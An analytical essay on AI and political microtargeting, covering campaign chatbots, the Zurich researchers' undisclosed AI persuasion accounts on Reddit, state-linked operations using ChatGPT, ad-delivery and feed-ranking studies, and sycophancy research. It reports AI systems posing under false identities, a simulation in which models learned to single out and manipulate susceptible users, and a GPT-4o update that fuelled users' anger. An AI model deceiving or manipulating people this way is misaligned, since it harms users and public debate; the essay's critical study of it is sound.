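Before Wisconsin's Supreme Court election in April 2026, a group called Defend Our Courts texted more than 1.1 million voters it had identified as undecided. Wisconsin Public Radio's *Thousands of Voters Chatted with AI Bot Before WI Supreme Court Election* (2026) quotes one of the texts, in which "a virtual assistant" offered to answer questions about the liberal candidate, Chris Taylor. By the group's count, just over 10,000 people replied, or about one in 110. Taylor won by a large margin, but without a comparison group we can't tell whether the chatbot helped.

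Convos, the company that built the chatbot, worked with ten campaigns in 2025 and hoped for more than a hundred in 2026, according to NPR's *Some are raising ethical concerns about political text messages using AI*. In almost all such campaigns, a person writes and sends the first text, and the AI takes over when somebody answers. So the campaign still selects its audience in advance from a list of voters, much as an advertiser does. The chatbot can then generate different messages for each person who replies.

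By late October some sceptics were using these tools. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* describes Ace Parsi, a Democratic candidate in West Virginia who called himself "personally pretty against AI" but used chatbots to text voters so that people would feel listened to. AI phone calls to voters began earlier. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *A Pa. congressional candidate became the first in the world to use* (2023) reports that an AI caller named Ashley had made thousands of calls for a Democratic candidate for Congress. In Axios' *GOP campaigns go all-in on AI* (2026), a Republican operative expected AI agents to try to persuade voters by phone.

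These chatbots also collect information for the campaign. Tom Carroll, a co-founder of Convos, told Deseret News (2026) that the company reports which questions, concerns and frustrations come up most often. A campaign could use such a summary to write a better message for everyone, without knowing who had complained about what.

Another product, IONCandidate, adds every exchange to the person's voter file and builds audience segments from "real conversation data rather than demographic proxies", according to a June 2026 announcement by Subtext, one of the two companies behind it. A man who told such a chatbot that the government had betrayed his mining town could then get messages about betrayal for the rest of the campaign.

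That description comes from the vendor, Subtext, and its figures need careful reading. Subtext reports a campaign of nearly 71,000 texts with a 2 per cent response rate, in which almost 14 per cent of those who engaged became donors and made 115 contributions. Two per cent of 71,000 is about 1,420 people, and 14 per cent of them would be about 200 donors, so the company must be counting only about 820 of those people as "engaged".

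### How people react to AI outreach

Voters seem to dislike the idea of a campaign chatbot, though not enough to make them less willing to talk to one. In *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*, Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026) surveyed 1,800 people in the United States and 1,800 in Britain. Each participant named a political issue that mattered to them, then read about a campaign that took the opposing side. The researchers randomly varied whether the campaign wanted to inform or persuade, and whether it would use a human campaigner or an AI chatbot.

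The table shows how much answers changed, on seven-point scales, when the campaigner was a chatbot instead of a person.

| Outcome | United States | Britain |
|---|---|---|
| Willingness to take part | +0.02 (not significant) | −0.03 (not significant) |
| Acceptability of the outreach | −0.58 | −0.55 |
| Expected positive impact | −0.44 | −0.31 |
| Perceived threat to freedom of opinion | +0.19 | +0.27 |
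| Intention to avoid future campaign contact | +0.38 | +0.50 |
| Negative view of the organisation | +0.55 | +0.48 |

Participants felt more threatened by an open attempt to persuade them than by the use of AI. Persuasive intent raised perceived threat by 0.87 points in the United States and 0.79 in Britain. AI did not make persuasive intent even more objectionable, contrary to Jungherr and Rauchfleisch's prediction. In Britain, a persuasive chatbot was less unpopular than the sum of the separate effects of AI and persuasive intent would suggest.

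Willingness to take part was low for both kinds of campaigner, which left little room for it to fall. Participants also judged a description without talking to a chatbot. More importantly, the campaign always opposed the participants' view. A divisive message usually takes the recipient's side, and people may be more forgiving of a chatbot that agrees with them.

The penalty also depends on people knowing they are dealing with AI. Campaigns have a reason not to disclose their chatbots, since they avoid the penalty until people find out.

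### The experiment on r/changemyview

Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers linked to the University of Zurich ran undisclosed AI accounts on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum with almost four million members. People there post an opinion for others to argue against and award a "delta" to a reply that changes their view.

The researchers' draft, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), describes three kinds of AI reply, which they assigned to posts at random. For generic replies, the models saw only the post. For personalised replies, they also received the writer's gender, age, ethnicity, location and political orientation, which another model had inferred from up to 100 of that person's earlier posts and comments. The third kind came from a model that was trained on the forum's style using past comments that had earned deltas.

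| Reply | Share that earned a delta | 95 per cent interval |
|---|---|---|
| Personalised | 18 per cent | 13 to 25 |
| Generic | 17 per cent | 12 to 23 |
| Forum style | 9 per cent | 5 to 14 |
| Human comments | 3 per cent | 2 to 3 |

The researchers claimed that their AI was three to six times as persuasive as people, and that users never raised concerns that AI might have written the comments. The experiment provides no real evidence that the personal data helped. Personalised replies, which The Decoder reported were the most persuasive, outperformed generic ones by only 1.2 percentage points. With about 160 posts in each group, the margin of error on that gap is roughly 8 points.

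Even for the generic replies, the models had a post in which the writer gave an opinion and the reasons for it, so they could answer those reasons directly. The experiment therefore tested whether demographic guesses add anything once someone has explained their view. An assistant whose user complains about a mine closure is in much the same position, and the user's age may add little.

The comparison with humans is weaker than it looks because the software wrote 16 drafts of each reply and posted the one another model judged best, while the human figure covers every direct reply to a post, including careless ones. The researchers partly addressed this by ranking individual users, and found the personalised AI did better than about 98 per cent of the forum's most successful debaters. But they excluded 583 of their 1,061 posts because somebody later deleted them. If people were more likely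 to delete posts after an unpleasant discussion, the remaining posts would make the AI look more successful than it was.

According to the forum's moderators, quoted in Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025), some of the AI accounts also took on false identities, including a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. A reader who awarded a delta may have been persuaded by false testimony rather than by the argument.

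The moderators made the experiment public in late April 2025 and complained to the university. Its ethics commission formally warned the principal investigator but at first declined to oppose publication because it considered the insights important and the risks minimal. Reddit banned the accounts and threatened legal action. The university then said the researchers had themselves decided not to publish, according to 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*. They withdrew the study after an outcry over its ethics, not because anyone had found an error in the data.

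Responsibility for the experiment remains in dispute. According to the draft, the university's ethics committee approved the experiment, but the university says the committee had called the plan "exceptionally challenging" and advised the researchers to inform participants as much as possible and follow Reddit's rules. The university also says the lead researcher had left before the experiment began, according to Swissinfo's *How a fake news study tested ethical research boundaries*.

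The experiment still shows that a small team could automatically profile strangers and argue with them under false identities for four months. Nobody checked the profiles with the users, so their accuracy is unknown. The users had also asked for opposing arguments, so the results don't show what happens when an account seeks out people with a grievance and agrees with them.

### State-linked operations

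AI companies' threat reports are the best source on how governments' propagandists use chatbots, though each company sees mainly what passes through its own models. The clearest case of profiling and tailoring in OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) involved messages to individual officials and analysts rather than the public. Users who were probably in China had ChatGPT draft emails inviting Americans to paid consultations. They asked for flattering references to each recipient's career and, in one case, supplied screenshots of the person's LinkedIn profile. OpenAI could not tell whether the users had sent the emails, and found no evidence that anyone replied.

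IT Brew (2025) describes an earlier OpenAI report in which people linked to Chinese government entities asked ChatGPT for help with profiling. This is weak evidence of targeted messaging, because profiling can also serve surveillance.

Operators trying to reach the public have mostly used AI to write in bulk. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes accounts linked to China that posed as Americans and Chinese immigrants and encouraged an influencer to keep criticising the United States. This resembles the Russian agency's use of false identities more than its selection of audiences, because the influencer already had followers.

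A Russian operation that OpenAI exposed in October 2026 relied even less on AI for its messages. Its staff used ChatGPT mainly to write reports to a superior, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026). They also ran a sham research centre in Latin America. Antoniuk reports in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (2026) that the centre's local employees apparently did their research in good faith and that much of what it published was their own work.

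OpenAI placed this operation in Category 5 of a six-step scale, the highest rating it had given any operation it had disrupted. The scale measures how far material spreads, not whether it changes minds. Some of the evidence also comes from the operators. *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (Huo, 2026) notes that they used the chatbot to update their bosses, and people reporting to their bosses have a reason to exaggerate.

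These cases show that state-linked operators can write fluently in many languages, maintain false identities and tailor a message to a named person, but not that tailoring made any of the operations more effective. None of the operations used a chatbot to draw out voters' grievances in conversation.

### What the providers forbid

OpenAI's *Political Campaigning Restrictions* prohibits anyone from using its services to decide which individuals should receive particular campaign messages, or to run a public-facing campaign chatbot. The ban also covers messages written for individuals or segments, even if a person reviews each one before it goes out. Campaigns may still use ChatGPT to summarise polls, analyse data and help draft a speech that a person will deliver.

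OpenAI defines political campaigning as producing or distributing messages at scale for or against a candidate, party or ballot measure. A chatbot that stirred up anger about the mine closure without mentioning any of these might fall outside that definition. Its operator could still break OpenAI's rules against election interference, deception or inferring sensitive attributes.

Anthropic used to ban all campaign content. In August 2025 it announced a narrower ban on political uses that are deceptive, disrupt democratic processes or involve voter and campaign targeting. The narrower ban allows more campaign writing than OpenAI does, but still prohibits choosing which voter gets which message.

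Google's generative AI policy of December 2024 and Meta's terms for its Llama 4 models, released in April 2025, did not single out campaigning. Google prohibited misleading claims about democratic processes and deceptive impersonation. Meta prohibited disinformation, presenting the model's output as human, and inferring sensitive facts about people without a legal right to do so. Either policy would probably have allowed an honest, clearly labelled campaign chatbot. Either company may have changed its rules since.

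It isn't clear how often campaigns break these rules, because vendors seldom say which model they use. Carroll says Convos differs from ChatGPT and Gemini because it relies only on the client's material. That explains where the chatbot gets its facts, but not which company's model writes the sentences.

### Refusals and open-weight models

A rule works better if the model itself refuses requests that break it. *Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations* (Williams et al., 2024) gave 13 models 2,200 malicious requests and found that most models broadly complied. The few that refused also turned down harmless questions about elections. *It's the thought that counts* (Kowal et al., 2025) found that many models would try to persuade a simulated user on harmful topics. Both studies predate the current models, and neither tested whether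 a model would sort voters by grievance.

Whether a model refuses also depends on what the operator tells it. The Zurich researchers falsely told their profiling model that the Reddit users had given informed consent, and the model had no way to check.

A chatbot's refusal may not stop an operation. In October 2025 a user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to help plan a campaign against Sanae Takaichi, who soon became Japan's prime minister. The plan would have exploited several grievances, including the cost of living and American tariffs. ChatGPT refused, but about two weeks later the user returned and asked it to polish a progress report on what was clearly the same campaign. OpenAI concluded that the operation had gone ahead without its model.

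The same user's reports described a wider programme that ran Chinese models such as DeepSeek and Qwen on its own computers. These are open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The developer can attach conditions to the download, but it doesn't see the conversations and can't cut off a user by closing an account. Profiling doesn't require the newest model either. Zaman and Garimella inferred attributes from people's chat histories using Llama 3.3, an open-weight model from 2024.

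Provider rules therefore restrain campaigns that want a good commercial model and have a reputation to lose, but they do much less to restrain a government that can run its own model.

### Finding people to talk to

Facebook gave the Russian agency an audience and a way to select people from it. Someone who runs a chatbot has to find an audience elsewhere, even with a better model.

In the Takaichi campaign, OpenAI found videos with single-digit views and posts that typically had no likes or replies, and the user reported that platforms had removed almost 200 of the operation's accounts within days. In another case, a user linked to Rybar, a Russian network on Telegram and X, generated seven short posts with a single request. Six appeared on X under different accounts. One post from an account with over 600,000 followers had more than 150,000 views, while another from an account with 827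 followers had 57, so follower count probably mattered far more than the text.

Texting reaches people directly, but few of them answer. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues measured an average shift of about 14 percentage points after a conversation with a persuasive AI. If each of the Wisconsin conversations had been as effective, the average shift across everyone whom Defend Our Courts texted would have been about 0.13 points:

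14 × (10,000 ÷ 1,100,000) ≈ 0.13

Higher reply rates would help campaigns that run chatbots by text. Marty Santalucia of Vector Political, another texting company, told NPR that 5 to 10 per cent of people respond and that some talk to the chatbot for hours. He also counted 20,000 to 30,000 conversations from 2.5 million texts, or about 1 per cent. Both figures could be right if he counts only longer exchanges as conversations. The people who reply are unlikely to be typical. People with a grievance may be more eager than most to tell a candidate about it, which would suit a campaign looking for them.

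The Zurich researchers avoided the problem by posting where people were already arguing. An operator can do the same on any open forum, but loses the privacy of a one-to-one chat, because everyone else in the thread can read the reply, object to it or report the account.

Operators can use advertising to draw a social platform's audience into private conversations. The most complete example in OpenAI's February report is a fraud with no political purpose. Scammers, probably in Cambodia, advertised a fake dating service to Indonesian men on social media, using keywords such as "golf", "yachts" and "fine dining" to find men who might be interested. The advertisements led to a chatbot posing as a flirtatious receptionist. The scammers' own messages suggest that they were dealing with hundreds of men at a time, though OpenAI could not verify this. OpenAI's investigators thought the targeted advertisements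 were a key reason that men responded.

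## Algorithms that find receptive people without being told to

An advertiser can choose a whole town as the audience for a message and leave the platform's software to predict who will click, watch or approve. If people with a grievance respond to the message more than others do, the software sends it to more of them, even though nobody instructed it to look for them. The Russian agency's advertisements also went through this kind of software.

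Experiments in political advertising have clearly shown algorithms selecting receptive people without being told to. Studies of social-media feeds have found that ranking by engagement favours hostile posts, but they have not found that it makes people lastingly more hostile. AI assistants trained on people's approval tend to agree with their users, which is different from making those users angrier.

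### How an auction selects sympathisers

Facebook holds an auction each time it has space to show someone an advertisement. Ali, Sapiezynski and colleagues explain in *Ad Delivery Algorithms* (2019) that the result depends on the advertiser's bid and on the software's estimates of how likely the user is to respond and how good the advertisement is. Facebook tells advertisers that it subsidises relevant advertisements, which can therefore beat higher bids, as in ChatGPT's auction.

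Suppose the fire-station campaigners offer $1 a click to reach homeowners north of the river. The software predicts that a retired firefighter has a 4 per cent chance of clicking and a newcomer to the town a 1 per cent chance. A shoe shop would pay 2 cents to show either of them an ad.

value of showing the firefighter the sentence = $1.00 × 0.04 = 4 cents

value of showing the newcomer the sentence = $1.00 × 0.01 = 1 cent

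The campaigners' formula included both the firefighter and the newcomer, but the shop beats them for the newcomer, so only the firefighter sees their message. They would have to offer more than $2 a click to reach the newcomer.

The predictions draw on more than past clicks on advertisements. Meta (2025) describes GEM, a large model that improves the predictions of the company's other advertising software. GEM learns from attributes such as age and location, and from histories of up to thousands of actions, including responses to ordinary posts as well as advertisements. Someone who often reads angry posts about the council could therefore be shown different advertisements, even if no advertiser asked to reach angry people. Meta says GEM raised conversions (purchases and other actions that advertisers want) by 5 per cent on Instagram and 3 per cent in Facebook's feed in one quarter of 2025.

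### One audience, two candidates

Ali and colleagues tested whether this process sorts people by politics. In 2019 they paid for Facebook ads promoting Bernie Sanders, ads promoting Donald Trump and neutral ones encouraging people to vote. All three kinds ran from the same account with the same target audience, budget and schedule. They also faced the same competition from other advertisers, so any difference in who saw them had to come from how the software treated their content.

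Facebook does not tell advertisers which party their viewers support, but it reports where the viewers live. The researchers uploaded a list of registered Democrats from one part of North Carolina and registered Republicans from another, so that a viewer's region revealed their party. They also used lists with the regions swapped, in case people in one region used Facebook more.

Although nobody had asked Facebook to favour either party, Democrats made up about 69 per cent of the people who saw the Sanders advertisement, 47 per cent of those who saw the neutral one and 39 per cent of those who saw the Trump one.

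In that test the researchers had asked Facebook for clicks, so some skew was to be expected. The skew grew when they instead asked it to reach as many people as possible, using its own categories for users likely to engage with liberal or conservative content. Liberals made up more than 60 per cent of the audience for Democratic advertisements and 25 per cent of the audience for Republican ones.

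Facebook's software could sort people before seeing how they reacted to an advertisement. Ali and colleagues created three advertisements that looked identical, each with an American flag and a call to register to vote. When the software checked the linked pages, it found a copy of Trump's website for one advertisement, Sanders's for another and a neutral site for the third, but everyone who clicked went to the same government page about voting. The audiences still differed by party. Reaching conservatives cost up to 1.5 times as much when the software had found the Sanders page as when it had found the Trump page. The software must have predicted people's responses partly from the content of the page.

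A new divisive message could reach receptive people quickly. If the software has learned from earlier advertisements that certain people respond to complaints about immigration, it can apply that pattern the first time a new complaint appears.

Facebook charged more to reach unsympathetic people but did not exclude them altogether. On the first day of one campaign aimed at conservatives, the Sanders advertisement reached 4,772 people and the Trump advertisement 7,588. In a week-long test with a budget of $100 a day for each advertisement and audience, the Sanders advertisement reached 17,964 conservatives, 18 per cent fewer than the Trump one. By the end of the week, the Trump advertisement cost more than $40 for every thousand liberals it reached, compared with $21 for the Sanders one.

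The researchers found no significant skew among people who had donated to political campaigns, and they suggest that Facebook may have known too little about those users to predict their response. The skew was also weaker in audiences of more than about 10,000 daily users. The software uses party only as far as it helps to predict a response, and a large group of conservatives may contain enough people who respond to a Sanders advertisement for the software to spend the money on them.

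Ali and colleagues spent less than $14,000 and could observe only their own advertisements, so they cannot say how large the skew was for real campaigns. Their experiment is still the best evidence that delivery software can select a political audience by itself, because they controlled nearly everything else.

### Later evidence on delivery

Studies of real campaigns have found similar patterns, but they are less able to isolate the software's contribution. In *Systematic discrepancies in the delivery of political ads on Facebook and Instagram*, Bär, Pierri and colleagues (2023) found considerable differences between the audiences that parties targeted and the people who saw their advertisements. Populist parties also got more views per euro.

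For a larger study, *Gender-based discrepancies in the algorithmic delivery of political ads on social media*, Bär, Corso and colleagues (2026) collected more than 110,000 advertisements from the 2024 European Parliament elections and concentrated on those that were not targeted by sex. After controlling for content, country, targeted age groups and other factors, they found that populist parties' advertisements reached a more male audience. In Sweden, men made up 71 per cent of the audience for far-right advertisements, and women made up 56 per cent of the audience for far-left ones.

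The study's abstract says that populists reached a male share about 6 percentage points higher, but the average difference was only about 3 points. The researchers measured the gap between the male and female shares, which grows by 6.2 points when the male share rises by 3.1 and the female share falls by the same amount. Advertisers' choices may also explain some of the difference, since a party that targets people interested in a mostly male sport will reach more men without specifying a sex.

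Price differences were modest when parties ran identical advertisements. *The Cost of Reach* reports an experiment in which three Dutch parties ran 135 advertisements with the same text and images before the 2022 municipal elections. One party paid about 10 per cent less than the others to reach a thousand users. The researchers expected parties to pay less to reach audiences likely to favour them, but this was not always the case.

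In 2024, Votta, Kruschinski and colleagues repeated the exercise in eight countries, with 30 parties and 630 advertisements that encouraged people to vote (*United in Diversity, Divided by Algorithms?*). Prices differed by an average of 4 per cent between parties in the same country, and a match between a party's usual voters and the people reached was only weakly associated with a lower price.

These results don't contradict Ali and colleagues, because the European advertisements all carried the same mild message and the researchers did not aim them at supporters of particular parties. Together, the experiments suggest that the software responds more to what an advertisement says than to who pays for it. If so, divisive messages should produce more skew than ordinary ones.

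An audience can also be lopsided for reasons unrelated to sympathy with the message. In *Into the Unknown*, Corpus and Koenecke (2026) list competition between advertisers and differences in how often groups engage with advertising, alongside predicted relevance. They cite an advertisement for science and engineering jobs that was shown disproportionately to men because other advertisers had made women more expensive to reach.

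Platforms can reduce skew when they have to. After the US housing department sued Meta over discrimination, the company agreed to bring the audiences of housing, job and credit advertisements closer to the groups eligible to see them. *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (2025) gives the measure that Meta uses for sex and race:

variance = ½ × sum of the differences between each group's share of the eligible audience and its share of the actual audience

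Meta aims to keep this variance below 10 per cent for most such advertisements, but its system does not correct for political leaning. If the same measure were applied to party, assuming equal numbers of eligible Democrats and Republicans, the Sanders advertisement would have a variance of 19 per cent (½ × (0.19 + 0.19)).

Advertisers are leaving more decisions to software such as Meta's Advantage+ tools, which can automate the choice of audience, budget and placement. A party can choose a broad audience and still reach a disproportionate number of people already inclined to agree with it, according to the University of Auckland's *Who decides which political ads you see online?* (2026).

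### Feeds that rank by engagement

No advertiser bids to show ordinary posts in a feed, so a recommendation system ranks them by predicted engagement. In April 2023, for example, Twitter's software predicted ten kinds of engagement, including retweeting, replying and staying on a tweet for at least two minutes.

Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, examined what this ranking favoured. In February 2023 they recruited 806 American Twitter users. For each user, they collected the first ten tweets the software would have shown and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants then rated all the tweets in random order without being told which list each came from.

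The table shows how the software's choices differed from the most recent tweets, in standard deviations.

| What participants reported | Difference |
|---|---|
| Strength of a political tweet's leaning to either side | +0.24 |
| Hostility towards the reader's political opponents | +0.24 |
| Anger expressed in political tweets | +0.75 |
| Reader's own anger after political tweets | +0.37 |
| Reader's feelings about their own side | +0.08 |
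| Reader's feelings about the other side | −0.17 |
| Wish to see political tweets like these | −0.18 |

The ranking made people on both the left and the right feel worse about their opponents. It followed a single rule, to show people what they would engage with, and this sent the two sides different messages with similar effects. The Russian agency had to set up separate pages and formulas to do that.

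The last row suggests that the software was not simply giving people what they wanted. Participants engaged with angry political tweets but said they would rather see fewer of them.

Milli and colleagues also built an alternative list from the tweets that each participant most wanted to see. It was less angry and less partisan, mainly because it contained fewer tweets from the other side and fewer attacks on the reader's own side. The proportion of tweets attacking the other side stayed about the same. Asking people what they want may produce a calmer feed that still confirms their resentments. This result is tentative because the researchers had only about twenty tweets per person to choose from. It still matters for assistants, because giving an answer a thumbs-up is more like stating a preference than like lingering on a tweet.

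### Moving hostile posts up and down

Milli and colleagues recorded people's reactions to each tweet as they read it. In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) changed people's feeds for a week to test whether the effect lasts after reading. In the summer of 2024, they recruited Democrats and Republicans who used X (formerly Twitter), and 1,256 completed the study. Participants installed a browser extension that reordered their feeds.

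A language model scored each political post for eight features, such as hostility to the other party and support for political violence. Posts with at least four of these features counted as hostile. In one experiment, the extension pushed hostile posts far down the feeds of a randomly chosen group. In the other, it added hostile posts that matched the participant's politics. The control groups' feeds kept their normal order.

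Participants rated their warmth towards the other party from 0 to 100 degrees. Those who saw fewer hostile posts ended the study 2.11 degrees warmer than their control group, and those who saw more ended it 2.48 degrees colder than theirs. Piccardi and colleagues compare each difference to about three years of the long-term trend in hostility between American parties. Both estimates are uncertain, with 95 per cent intervals of 0.15 to 4.06 and −4.79 to −0.17.

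The extra hostile posts also raised people's anger by about 5 points out of 100 while they were scrolling, and removing such posts lowered it by the same amount. Neither change was detectable in the survey after the experiment.

This is good evidence that hostile posts chosen to suit a person's politics can make that person dislike the other side more. It is weaker evidence that ranking by engagement has this effect, because the researchers chose the posts. In their data, political posts got more engagement than other posts, but hostile political posts got no more than moderate ones. Removing hostile posts also had no measurable effect on how often people visited the site, shared posts or liked them. A platform might be able to show fewer hostile posts without losing much engagement, though a small loss could have gone undetected in a study of this size.

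Larger experiments on Facebook and Instagram found no such effect on attitudes. In one, described by Milli and colleagues, Guess and colleagues (2023) replaced the usual ranking with chronological order for some users during the 2020 election campaign and found no significant change in hostility between parties two weeks to three months later. In another from the same election, cited by Piccardi and colleagues, changing people's exposure to like-minded sources also had no detectable effect.

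The results differ partly because the experiments changed different things. Chronological order removes the engagement ranking but keeps hostile posts by accounts the person follows, while the browser extension directly changed the number of hostile posts people saw. Hostile posts can therefore affect people even if switching off the ranking makes little difference. Changing some users' feeds also doesn't change how people write posts. If years of engagement ranking have led people to write angrily, as Milli and colleagues suggest may have happened, a chronological feed will contain many angry posts too.

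### What TikTok did with a political interest

The experiments on X and Facebook provide little evidence about whether a feed moves people towards increasingly one-sided material over time. *Algorithmic Audit of Personalisation Drift in Polarising Topics on TikTok* (Pecher, Tuna and colleagues, 2026) looked for such a drift with 68 simulated American accounts. A language model decided which videos matched each account's assigned interest and opinion. The account watched those videos in full, liked and bookmarked them, and skipped almost everything else.

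One group of 32 accounts began by watching 25 videos on one side of a divisive subject. They then used TikTok for about an hour a day for 15 days, responding to videos on the same side and to cooking videos, which served as a neutral comparison. The eight accounts that started with American politics received 5,117 political videos in total, while those that started with vaccines received 126 videos on that subject and those that started with climate change received six.

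Political videos soon made up 60 to 80 per cent of what the political accounts saw. Most matched the side the account had started with, left or right, and the proportion did not grow over time. The software had detected a political preference and kept showing videos that matched it. The audit did not record how hostile the videos were, so it can't show whether they became more hostile.

In another group, four accounts responded equally to left-wing and right-wing videos. The mix they received went from about 85 to about 90 per cent left-leaning on the researchers' scale. The sample was small, and Pecher and colleagues suggest that political events during the test in January 2026 may explain the result. Some earlier audits found that TikTok favoured right-wing videos, so any general lean probably depends on what is popular at the time.

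A harmless interest could also displace a divisive one. When TikTok accounts started with both cooking and a divisive subject, cooking filled their feeds almost completely, even for accounts interested in politics. The same may happen to a real user who has a grievance and several hobbies, though cooking is unusually popular on TikTok.

### Assistants trained on approval

A feed can select only from posts that other people have written. If nobody has posted about the closed mine, the man who feels betrayed by the government will see nothing about it, however much data the software has about him. An assistant can write something that suits him whenever he asks.

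A feed adapts to one person's latest swipes, whereas a company usually trains an assistant on ratings from many people, then gives the same model to everyone. Training can therefore teach the assistant a general habit, such as agreeing with the user, which it then applies to the views it finds in the conversation or stored memory.

Training an AI assistant increases a score for how much people, or software that imitates their judgments, approve of its answers. Paid raters supply much of the evidence, and users can add to it by clicking thumbs-up or thumbs-down.

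In an early simulation, reported in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained small language models on ratings from simulated users. Some of these users rewarded harmful answers, such as encouragement to act on a destructive impulse, and the models learned to give them. Even when only 2 per cent of users rewarded manipulation, the models learned to identify those users from the conversation and manipulate them, while behaving normally with the others.

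Of the systems described here, this one comes closest to microtargeting that nobody requested. It would be hard to detect, because a tester who behaved like the other 98 per cent would see an ordinary assistant. But the researchers had built the weakness into the simulated users and trained directly on those users' ratings, so the experiment shows what such training can produce and doesn't establish how companies' assistants behave.

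A milder version of the problem reached the public in April 2025, when OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because it had made ChatGPT too eager to please. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI explained that it had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that this and other changes had probably weakened the signal that limited flattery. The company acknowledged that the model had gone beyond agreeing with users, also validating their doubts and fuelling their anger. It did not report how often this happened or say that the model had singled out people with political grievances.

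### Agreement with a user's politics

The evidence that assistants adjust their political answers to the user is more direct. In the test of ChatGPT's memory described earlier, its answers on unrelated subjects changed depending on whether the researchers had stored Republican or Democratic opinions. But those opinions were invented and unusually explicit.

*Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain, Park and colleagues, 2025) compared models' answers with and without two weeks of real chat history from 38 people. The models generally became more agreeable when they had the history, and memory profiles summarizing the user tended to have the largest effect. Some models became more agreeable even when given artificial conversations unrelated to the user, which suggests that the length of the conversation alone can matter.

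Separately, the model's tendency to reflect the user's point of view increased only when it could correctly infer that view from the history. An assistant's ability to echo a grievance is therefore limited by its ability to detect one, and most chats contain little evidence of the user's politics. The study had only 38 participants, too few to show how common the effect is among users in general.

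Neither study shows that training on approval caused the political adjustment. A model may instead be continuing the text it received in the same spirit, or processing the text as an instruction to personalise. The effect on the user would be the same, but a company would need to know the cause to prevent it.

### Agreeing with a grievance and inflaming it

Suppose the man from the mining town writes that the government betrayed the town. An assistant that replies "You're right, they did" is agreeing with him without introducing new hostility, though it could still make him surer of what he already believes. If it also says that people in the capital despise him and that he should be angrier, it is introducing new hostility and trying to inflame his grievance.

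Experiments suggest that agreement has this effect. In *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025) had 3,285 people talk to chatbots about political subjects in three experiments. Brief conversations with chatbots that agreed with them made people's views more extreme and more certain, while chatbots that disagreed had the opposite effect. People preferred the agreeable chatbots and considered them unbiased. These chatbots changed people's views mainly by presenting one-sided facts, but people enjoyed the conversations because the chatbots validated them.

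A similar pattern appears in private quarrels. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, asked some participants to discuss a conflict from their own lives with an AI model. Those who talked to a model that took their side became more convinced they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also trusted the model more and were more willing to use it again, so a company that trained its model on their approval would reward the behaviour that hardened their position.

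That experiment comes closest to testing what happens when an assistant agrees with someone who feels wronged. But the other party was usually one person the participant knew, and being unwilling to apologise to a friend is different from being hostile to immigrants or people in the capital. The researchers also set the models to be agreeable, so the results show how agreement affects people, but not how often ordinary assistants agree with them.

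Researchers have shown that assistants can lean towards a user's apparent politics, and that agreement can strengthen a belief. None of these studies shows that an assistant trained on approval learns to stir up anger against a group. The Twitter results give some reason to doubt that it would, because participants said they wanted fewer angry political tweets, although they still accepted attacks on their opponents. People who rate an assistant's answers may likewise reward calm answers that tell them they are right.

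## Who can see the targeting and which rules limit it

Anyone can now study whom the Russian agency tried to reach, because Facebook kept a file on each advertisement and Congress obtained the files. An AI assistant's reply may also leave a record, but usually only the user and the company can read it. Most rules on political advertising apply to messages that somebody pays to publish, so they don't cover many conversations with assistants.

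### How the Facebook case came to light

Facebook found the agency's advertisements in its own records and gave them to Congress in 2017, but the public could not examine the full set until May 2018, 18 months after the election. Facebook's advertising system still accepted most of the targeting formulas, so Ribeiro and colleagues could re-run them. They published the advertisements and the make-up of their audiences on a public website.

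Little of this would work for a reply in a private chat. Facebook could search for advertisements paid for in roubles, but nobody buys an ordinary reply. Congress could publish an advertisement without exposing the people who saw it, but a reply about the mine closure makes little sense without the user's messages, and publishing those could expose the user. A researcher who typed the same question later would probably get a different answer, because the original depended on the user's earlier messages and stored memories, and companies keep replacing their models.

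An operator's instructions to an AI assistant are the closest equivalent to an ad's targeting formula. If a campaign told its chatbot to use the betrayal message with residents who blame the government, that instruction would record the selection as plainly as the ad criterion "interested in Malcolm X" did. A company that rents out its model may hold a copy of the instructions, but if the campaign runs an open-weight model on its own computers, only the campaign has them. A tendency that a model acquired in training doesn't appear in any instructions.

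Ribeiro and colleagues also suggested that Facebook could catch divisive advertisements earlier by having human reviewers start with those targeted very narrowly by race or politics and those with exceptionally high click rates. An AI assistant's ordinary replies provide neither signal, so its provider would have to search the text of conversations.

### What advertisement archives record

Facebook and Google opened public archives of political advertisements in 2018. The Digital Services Act, the EU's main law on online platforms, later required very large platforms and search engines to keep archives of all their advertisements. Each entry must show the advertisement, who paid for it, when it ran, how many people it reached and the main attributes used to include or exclude people. Companies must keep each entry available for a year after the advertisement last appears.

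These archives can expose misuse. In CDT's *Joint Statement against X's Sensitive Ads Targeting* (2025), campaigners drew on X's archive to report that major brands, public bodies and financial institutions had apparently targeted people by political opinion, religion, health and sexual orientation.

For political advertisements, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/900* (2024) requires much more. Archive entries must stay available for seven years. Those who target an advertisement must disclose the groups they selected, the attributes used to include and exclude people, the reasons for choosing them, and whether an AI system did the targeting. Journalists, approved researchers and election observers can also request records on an advertisement's funding and sponsor, and normally get an answer within a month. The legal scholar Max van Drunen describes the archives and the requests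 as new sources of data for researchers.

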